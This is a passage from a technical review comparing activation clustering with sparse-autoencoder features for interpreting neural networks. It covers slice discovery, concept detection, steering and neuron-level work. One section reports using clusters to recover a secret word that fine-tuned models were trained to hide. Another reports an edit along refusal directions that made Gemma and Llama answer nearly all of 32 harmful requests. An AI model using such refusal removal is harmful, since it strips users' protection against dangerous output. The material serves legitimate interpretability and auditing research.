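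Correcting a classifier with poor cluster labels can make it worse. One method, RR-ClArC, trains the classifier to be less sensitive to the cue's concept activation vector. On images of ovarian follicles, it raised the score from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Some of this difference may be noise, because in the task with the small square, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets were almost identical.

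### Groups on which a model does badly

A model can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on a particular subgroup of inputs, which researchers call a slice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that looks for slices whose members are similar and share a type of mistake.

Domino first turns each input into a vector with CLIP or a similar model that represents inputs and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture of normal clouds, as in the mixture models described earlier, but each cluster also has its own probabilities for the correct label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. The share of an input that belongs to cluster j is proportional to

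πⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the input's vector, πⱼ is the cluster's weight, and γ controls how much the labels and predictions matter.

Suppose a bird detector predicts "bird" for a picture of an empty sky. Cluster A contains skies that the detector usually gets right. In this cluster, the label is "no bird" with 95% probability, and the prediction is "bird" with 5% probability. Cluster B contains skies that the detector usually gets wrong, and both probabilities are 90%. The clusters have equal weight, but the picture's vector fits A three times as well as B.

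If γ is 0, mistakes don't count and B's share of the picture is only 25%. If γ is 1, the two clusters score 3 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.14 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so B's share rises to 85%. A very large γ would group inputs almost entirely by label and prediction, whatever they looked like.

Finally, Domino names each cluster. It averages the vectors in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches what remains.

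#### How often Domino found the planted slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one planted slice on which the classifier did badly because the slice was rare in training, many of its labels were wrong, or a cue correlated with the class was misleading there. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the name it ranked first was correct in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

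On one type of weakness, misleading correlations in photographs, a simple baseline that grouped the images by correct label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

Domino's vectors come from another model, so it isn't strictly a method for interpreting the classifier. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried the classifier's own last-layer activations. On photographs, this lowered the share of a cluster's top ten members that belonged to the planted slice by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for misleading correlations, and the researchers point out that a classifier that relies on a cue probably represents it.

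This suggests that searching a network's own activations may miss some of its weak spots. A classifier may do badly on a rare subgroup because it never learned to distinguish that subgroup from other inputs, in which case its activations may not group the members together. A separate model can help find such a subgroup, but using one doesn't show how the classifier processed its members.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

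A cluster of mistakes is only useful if someone can work out what the mistakes have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The students looked at groups of 20 pictures containing an object the model was supposed to detect, such as an aeroplane, a giraffe or broccoli. The model's misses were marked in red. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on.

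The groups came from Domino, from PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's mistakes. To check a description, Johnson and colleagues collected up to 40 pictures that matched it. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They could find enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Average number of pictures that fitted, out of 20 |
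|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. The check may also have favoured Domino slightly, because the researchers used CLIP to search for matching pictures and Domino uses CLIP to form its clusters. However, they confirmed every match by eye.

A clear theme didn't make a description more likely to be correct. Across Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures.

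Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of aeroplanes at sunset and the model misses 30% of them, the same rate as for all aeroplanes. An algorithm could still fill a group of 20 from those 150 misses. A person would see a clear theme and wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with sunsets.

People also saw different themes in the same group. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, all three descriptions were different.

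A description therefore needs to be tested on all the inputs that match it, including those the model gets right. In text, these inputs are often hard to find. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, give the example of a developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims. Searching for "Muslim" and "Islam" misses comments that use neither word. Their tool, SemSlicer, turns the description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in the dataset.

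However, the language model can interpret the description too broadly. In this example, one comment SemSlicer selected is about Turkey's government and doesn't mention religion. If many of the selected comments are like this, the test is no longer about comments on Muslims. Reading a random sample of the selected texts would show whether this has happened.

### A secret word

Clusters can also help find information that a model has learned not to reveal. Rumbelow tested this with exemplar partitioning on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model. Other researchers had fine-tuned each version to play a guessing game in which it gives clues about a secret word, such as *gold*, but never says it.

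For each version, Rumbelow collected activation vectors at layer 32 from 500 transcripts of the game, using only the two formatting tokens at the start of each of the model's turns. These tokens are always the same, so they can't contain the secret word. Rumbelow divided the vectors into regions, ran the original model on the same transcripts, and looked for regions that contained vectors from the fine-tuned version but none from the original.

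To read such a region, Rumbelow compared its mean with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one new region had the secret word among its four closest tokens, and in 12 of those the secret word was the closest. For *book* and *song*, the closest tokens included related words such as *novels* and *musicians*. Counting these two, the search succeeded in 19 versions and failed for *rock* and *salt*.

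Chance is an unlikely explanation. The vocabulary has over 89,000 tokens and no version had more than 121 regions, so if the rankings were random, a given word would appear in some region's top four less than 1% of the time. A stricter check would look for the other versions' secret words in each version, in case the game itself produces regions for common words.

The figure of 19 depends on knowing the secret word. Rumbelow produced the list of new regions without using the word, but then picked the region that matched it best. An automatic rule that considered only the two regions with the largest surplus of vectors from the fine-tuned version found the secret word in 13 versions. The words it missed included *cloud*, whose region contained only five vectors.

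The result also depends heavily on the layer. For *gold*, the secret word was among the three closest tokens at layers 16, 28, 32 and 36, but thousands of places down the list at layers 20, 24 and 40. Someone who didn't know the word would have to read the regions at several layers and decide which ones were meaningful.

Rumbelow also gave another model the closest tokens from the region with the largest surplus and had it guess the word. The tokens improved the guesses for *gold*, *smile* and *moon* but made them worse for *chair* and *flag*. For *chair*, the region's closest tokens were words like "Sure" and "OK". For *flag*, the model often guessed *banner*.

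Auditing a real model this way would require access to an earlier version without the secret. A secret that isn't a single word would also be harder to read. A hidden goal, for instance, might produce a new region but have no single token that describes it.

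## Choosing between clusters and features

The choice between clusters and features depends mainly on whether the research question requires separating an activation vector into the properties it represents. A region describes the vector as a whole, which was enough in the search for secret words because a region only had to be new. Features are more useful when a researcher wants to know which of several properties a vector represents, or how strongly.

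### One centroid or a sum of directions

An SAE is closely related to k-means. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) write k-means as an autoencoder in *SplInterp*. The encoder turns a vector into a list with a 1 for the nearest centroid and a 0 for each of the others, and the decoder looks up that centroid. The squared reconstruction error is then the k-means objective J. An SAE loosens this by allowing several entries to be nonzero at once and each to take any positive value.

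With three clusters, k-means replaces *cats*, which is (5, 1) in the table of five words, with the centroid (4.5, 0.5). An SAE can reconstruct all five words exactly. If n₁ and n₂ are the activities of the two neurons, its encoder computes

animal = ReLU(n₁ − n₂) / 4

vehicle = ReLU(n₂ − n₁) / 4

plural = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 4) / 2

For *cats* this gives 1, 0 and 1. The decoder adds the animal direction (4, 0) to the plural direction (1, 1) and gets (5, 1).

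An SAE also divides activation space into regions, since all inputs that activate the same set of entries go through the same linear calculation. K-means with 13 centroids has 13 regions, while a TopK SAE with 13 dictionary entries, which keeps only the K largest, has up to 286 when K is 3. K-means can put a centroid anywhere, but Budd and colleagues prove that the SAE can't place its regions freely. The centre of each region is the average of the encoder directions for its active entries.

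An SAE isn't the most accurate autoencoder that applies one linear rule per region. Budd and colleagues show that the best one combines k-means-like regions with separate directions of variation inside each region. A mixture of factor analyzers has much the same form. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in a plane, the SAE's error fell between that of k-means and that of k-means with one extra direction per cluster.

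The SAE loses some accuracy but uses the same directions in every region. A local model of the five words would need one plural direction for the animal region and another for the vehicle region, and it wouldn't show that the two represent the same property. An SAE can use one entry for plural in both regions.

### The cost of not adding

Each added property multiplies the number of clusters needed to separate every combination, but only adds to the number of dictionary features. In the earlier example, 8 colours, 2 languages and 3 grammatical roles require 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 clusters but only 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 features. Adding a property with four values would raise these numbers to 192 and 17.

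Suppose that each value has its own direction, all at right angles, with a length of 3 for colours, 2 for languages and 1 for roles. Two words that differ in colour are then at least 2 × 3² = 18 apart in squared distance. A difference in language adds 8, and a difference in role adds 2. Exemplar partitioning gives the following regions, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold on squared distance | Regions | What the members share |
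|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 18 | 8 | Colour |
| Between 2 and 8 | 16 | Colour and language |
| Below 2 | 48 | Colour, language and role |

No threshold produces two regions for the languages or three for the roles. At the finest resolution, each region also has little data. If 48,000 words are split equally among the 48 regions, each region holds 1,000, while an SAE can learn a role from 16,000. A combination that never occurred in the data has no region, although a sum of learned features can still represent it.

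Keeping an input's distances to all the exemplars recovers some of the information lost when it is given a single label. In Rumbelow's experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", the prompts fell into three coarse regions according to their final colour. The second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the absent colour. However, a vector can be close to two exemplars without being their sum, so the distances still don't split it into parts.

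The counting argument for features is strongest when properties combine freely. Adding features together gains little when the categories exclude one another, such as the subjects of exam questions.

It also assumes that the SAE will find the 13 features, which the usual training objective doesn't guarantee. The objective in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalises each active feature by the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. With three features for colour, language and role, the penalty would be 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 per word. With a single entry for the whole combination, it would be √14, or about 3.7, and the reconstruction would be just as good. An SAE with 48 entries could therefore lower its loss by learning the 48 clusters instead.

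In a real layer, the possible combinations far outnumber the entries, so the SAE has to share features between inputs. It may still give common combinations their own entries. The known failures of SAEs that Barez and colleagues list in their survey include feature splitting, where one feature breaks up into narrower ones, and feature absorption, where a narrow feature takes over some of a broader one's inputs. Like clusters, SAEs also favour properties that account for a lot of variance, so both can miss a weak property.

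### Detecting a named concept

Rumbelow compared regions with SAE features on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting 500 concepts in text. The concepts include "biographical information about a person" and "references to debugging processes and tools". They come from automatically generated descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

Each concept has 144 texts, half of which contain the concept, for choosing or training a detector, and another 72 for testing it. The detector gives every text a score, and the benchmark measures the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

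To use a region as a detector, Rumbelow took the highest cosine similarity between the region's mean and any token in the text. For each concept, the region that worked best on the 144 texts then went on to the test. The selected SAE feature came from the same kind of search, over about 16,000 features. These are the results at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B:

| Detector | How it uses the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
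|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a trained intervention | Training | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | Training | 0.946 |
| Difference between the two class means | Training | 0.946 |
| Region mean, from 5,796 regions | Selection | 0.937 |
| Classifier based on word counts | Training | 0.931 |
| Selected SAE feature | Selection | 0.911 |
| SAE feature assigned to the concept in advance | None | 0.755 |

The region came close to the linear probe, although the clustering itself used no labels. The evidence that it is better than the selected SAE feature is weaker, because its score of 0.937 is the best of ten combinations of resolution and readout. Region means beat the SAE feature at four of the five resolutions, but exemplars did so at only one, and they scored 0.832 with the same 5,796 regions. The first version of the paper reported a best score of 0.881, which is below the SAE feature's. It is safer to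 conclude that regions can match selected SAE features on this task than that they outperform them.

A classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.931, so vocabulary is enough to recognise most of these concepts, which limits what the benchmark can show about either method. The test also uses a region's mean as a direction, much as one would use an SAE feature, and doesn't require a token to belong to the region it resembles. It therefore shows that clustering can find useful directions, but not that assigning each input to one cluster is enough.

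The two SAE scores come from the same dictionary, but the feature whose description supplied the concept was usually worse at detecting that concept than some other feature. A researcher who picks features by their descriptions could miss much of what an SAE can detect.

Rumbelow also ran a test in which region membership matters. A linear classifier predicted properties such as a text's language, its sentiment or a person's profession from the share of the text's tokens in each region. With 203 regions at layer 12, it reached 82% of the accuracy of a classifier that used the full activation vectors. With 20,295 regions, it reached 90.5%. These percentages overstate how informative the regions are, because guessing also gets some answers right. If half the examples of each property are positive, the regions provided about 62% and 80% of the possible improvement over guessing.

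Building the 5,796 regions took 3.6 million tokens, about 1,100 times fewer than the four billion used to train the SAE. The difference in computation may be larger or smaller, because the two methods do different work on each token.

### Controlling an output

A good detector may have no effect on the model's output, so the comparison also needs causal tests. Shafran and colleagues used MIB, a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation vector that carries one variable. The researcher changes only that part and checks whether the output changes as it should. In three of the four tasks, the variable is a place's continent, country or language. In the fourth, it is the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

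For both the SAEs and the mixtures of factor analyzers, a supervised procedure picked the few components that best matched the variable. DAS, a fully supervised method, learns the relevant part of the space directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the layer's main directions of variation, without any clusters. The scores are accuracies in percent:

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
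|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
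| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the training data. Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures for this test on the benchmark's own training examples, but took the SAE scores from earlier published results. SAEs trained on general text would have had to cover many topics besides the benchmark's cities and exam questions.

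Each region in the mixtures also has its own directions, so the mixtures' success can't be credited to clusters alone. In the test described earlier that allowed only region centres, Gemma still scored 86, 64 and 59 on the three tasks about places, but its accuracy on the answer position dropped to 39%. A place's continent apparently determines which region its vector is in, whereas the answer position is a difference between vectors in the same region. Ordinary PCA also handles the answer position well, and does better than the mixture on Llama, so dividing the space into regions seems to help little with this variable.

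Edits can fail to change even facts about places if the regions are too coarse. Rumbelow tried similar edits with 203 general-purpose regions, describing each vector by a single region and a length. The score for changing the intended attribute was only 0.05 to 0.06.

Shafran and colleagues also compared the two approaches at steering text towards a theme. In Gemma, moving a vector towards a region's centre had about twice the median score of adding an SAE feature. In Llama, the median was about a third higher, except at one layer. The score depends on how well the output fits a written description, and the SAE descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, so a feature with a poor description would score badly even if it had a clear effect. ReFT-r1 and prompting both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

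In practice, interventions often turn clusters into directions. To study refusal, Rumbelow took the means of all the regions that contained only harmful requests, then replaced the part of each vector that lies in the span of those means with the corresponding part of the average harmless region. At layer 14, Gemma went from answering none of 32 harmful requests to answering 28, and Llama from none to 29. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Clustering supplied the directions, but the edit adds and subtracts them, as a feature-centric method does.

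### Is 0.96 against 0.29 a fair comparison?

The most striking figure in favour of regions is Shafran and colleagues' interpretability fraction. It measures how much of a decomposed activation vector a person can make sense of. If a method writes the vector as a sum of parts vᵢ, the fraction is

IF = (total length of the interpretable parts) / (total length of all the parts)

Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activation vectors with each method. The average was 0.96 for mixtures of factor analyzers and 0.29 for SAEs.

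However, Shafran and colleagues tested the two methods differently. A mixture splits each vector into only two parts, the region's centre and the offset within the region. They judged the centre by a description of its region's typical members. For the offset, graduate students compared the region's members closest to the vector with those furthest from it. The offset counted as interpretable if the closest members shared a concept that was weak or absent among the furthest. An SAE feature counted only if a language model judged that its existing Neuronpedia description related to the text at hand. The model agreed fairly well with human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61).

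Nobody had to name an offset in advance, and differences are easy to see when near neighbours are compared with the most distant members. The SAE features depended on prewritten descriptions, which the AxBench result suggests are often poor. More of these features might have passed if they had been treated the same way as the offsets.

The formula also favours the mixture because all activation vectors share a component. Suppose the average vector has a length of 10, a region's centre differs from it by 1 at a right angle, and the offset within the region has a length of 2. If only the centre is interpretable, the fraction is 10.05/12.05, or 0.83. Subtracting the average first would reduce it to 1/3. An SAE can put the shared component into its decoder's bias, a constant vector that the formula leaves out.

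The result reflects a real difference in convenience. Two parts are easier to read than dozens, and Shafran and colleagues found that about 75% of the active SAE features had no clear relation to the text. But a broad description such as "film genres" can account for most of a vector's length and still omit the detail that determines the next word. The figures are therefore weak evidence that regions explain three times as much as SAE features.

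### How far regions and SAE features overlap

If both methods found the same natural units, their results should largely match. Rumbelow tested this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by comparing the 100 tokens most similar to each region's mean with the 100 tokens that most strongly activated each SAE feature. A strong match means that the two sets share more than half their tokens.

| Number of regions | Regions with a strongly matching SAE feature | SAE features with a strongly matching region |
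|---|---|---|
| 203 | 19.7% | 0.28% |
| 1,193 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

The last column had to be low for the small dictionaries, because 203 regions can't cover about 14,000 features. The bottom row is more informative, since there are more regions than features. About 2,200 regions match about 1,100 features, or about two regions per matched feature. This fits the idea that fine clustering splits a feature by whatever else is present.

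Most regions and most features have no strong match in the other method. Gordon and colleagues found SAE matches for about half of their clusters, but they clustered a different quantity and used a looser definition of a match. Rumbelow warns that low overlap doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds, because one concept could correspond to a single feature and a dozen regions. Still, a researcher can't substitute one method for the other and expect the same list.

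### What features do better

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. A cluster label gives one description of a token, while an SAE lists several properties and how strongly each is present.

The features often represented something more general than particular words. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to the same concept in several languages. An input-centric method could also group such inputs, but only if the concept affected the distances between their representations more than the language or wording did.

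Templeton and colleagues found that the less often a concept occurs, the more features an SAE tends to need before one of them represents it. Clustering can also isolate a rare state if the whole vector is unusual. A rare property that only slightly changes an otherwise ordinary vector is much harder to find by clustering.

Features are also more useful for tracing a circuit, the chain of internal steps that leads to an output. Because features add up, a researcher can calculate how much each one contributes to a feature in a later layer. Arora and colleagues built a complete circuit-tracing procedure with MLP neurons instead of SAE features. A sequence of clusters, such as a cluster path, shows which states a model passes through but not which part of one state produced the next.

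### Where SAEs fail

The larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as features that were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest still had nearly 12 million live features, compared with about 1 million in the smallest. Some dead features may just be very rare, since a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually be missing from the sample. The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

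SAE features can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose trained large SAEs on the same data from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched, according to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026). A feature that appears in one run may therefore reflect one of many equally good ways to divide up the same activity.

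Clusters don't avoid this problem, since exemplar regions also change with the order of the data.

#### Good scores on random networks

A more basic problem is that SAE features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

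The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. They were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. Even a network with random weights turns occurrences of the same token into similar vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for that token that is easy to describe correctly.

Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas most features in random models continued to respond to only one or a few. A high interpretability score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, so researchers should also measure the score on a random copy of the network.

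Clusters, like features, need to be compared with those from an untrained network. In the decoy test on the Qwen tree, a method that grouped tokens by spelling could have scored almost perfectly, so an untrained network might do well too.

### Small SAEs as clustering tools

Clusters and SAE features differ less when the SAE's dictionary is small. Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs with only 5 to 50 features to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning, treating each feature as a category. They averaged the activation vectors over each sentence, assuming that a sentence does one to three things, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They call this a form of subspace clustering. When they needed a single label for a sentence, they used its most active feature.

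These small SAEs were much more stable than large ones. Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-feature SAE five times on a seven-billion-parameter model and matched the features between every pair of runs. On average, 93.3% of the matched feature pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The names of 14 of the 15 categories also matched labels that people had written.

To choose the number of categories, they scored each set for how consistently a language model could use it, how completely it covered the sentences and how distinct the categories were. The combined score levelled off at about 10 to 20 categories. As with clusters, the number partly reflects what is convenient to read, so it doesn't show that a model has, say, 15 kinds of reasoning step.

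Venhoff and colleagues trained a separate steering vector for each category, because an SAE is trained to find directions that explain variance, and these may not control behaviour. They used the vectors to make a base model reason more like a reasoning model, a version of it with extra training for reasoning. The reasoning model was used to determine when to apply each vector. This closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the extra training had used reinforcement learning, but only 11% when the reasoning model had learned from another model's written solutions. The categories were about equally good in both cases, so a clear set of categories doesn't guarantee usable controls.

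### Are single neurons enough?

If individual neurons can be interpreted on their own, a feature-centric method doesn't need a learned dictionary and avoids its instability. Several results from late 2026 suggest this is possible.

Cammarata returned to the early image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. One of the best-known mixed neurons responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

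The same report quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata also presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading even if its function is simple. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token *John* in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone looking for what those inputs have in common would probably call the neuron mixed, but it has the same effect on the output in both contexts.

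Clusters can have the same problem. A cluster can group inputs because they lead to the same output, and this reason may not be visible in the inputs. Comparing the cluster's centroid with the vocabulary, as Rumbelow did for the secret words, is a useful check on a label based on the cluster's members.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

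#### How many neurons one has to read

Interpretable neurons are less helpful if every token involves thousands of them. Tigges and colleagues tested whether that many are needed in a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks, or about 8%, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many per token. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms and still harder to read in full.

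Tigges and colleagues themselves use clustering to interpret neurons. They group the small circuits involving a neuron into modes, each with its own contexts and function. Most neurons have only one mode, according to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). CircuitLens clusters the causes of a transcoder feature's activity for a similar reason.

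These findings concern the neurons inside MLPs. Most of the clusterings in recent language models use the residual stream, which has no neurons, so clean neurons wouldn't make them unnecessary. The findings do weaken the case for choosing clusters just to avoid training an SAE, because a researcher can now try the neurons first.

### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
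|---|---|---|
| What broad kinds of input does a layer separate? | K-means or exemplar regions at several resolutions | Whether a null baseline gives similar clusters |
| Which inputs does the network represent like this one? | Nearest neighbours, or the input's region | Whether the similarity is only in wording or position |
| Has fine-tuning created a new internal state? | Regions built from the same texts for both versions | Whether the new region reappears in a second run |
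| Does a text contain a concept for which there are labelled examples? | A linear probe | Whether word counts do equally well |
| Which properties does one vector combine? | SAE features | Whether the features reappear with another seed |
| Does a layer represent a rare or weak property? | A probe if there are examples, otherwise a large SAE | Whether the property was too rare in the data to find |
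| How does a vector differ from others in its cluster? | The offset in a mixture of factor analyzers | Whether changing the offset changes the output |
| What sequence of steps produced an output? | Neurons or transcoder features, traced as a circuit | Whether intervening on the steps has the predicted effect |
| What kinds of step occur in long reasoning? | A small SAE or k-means on sentence averages | Whether people can apply the categories to new sentences |
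| How can one steer a model towards a known theme? | A prompt or a supervised direction | Whether the text stays fluent |
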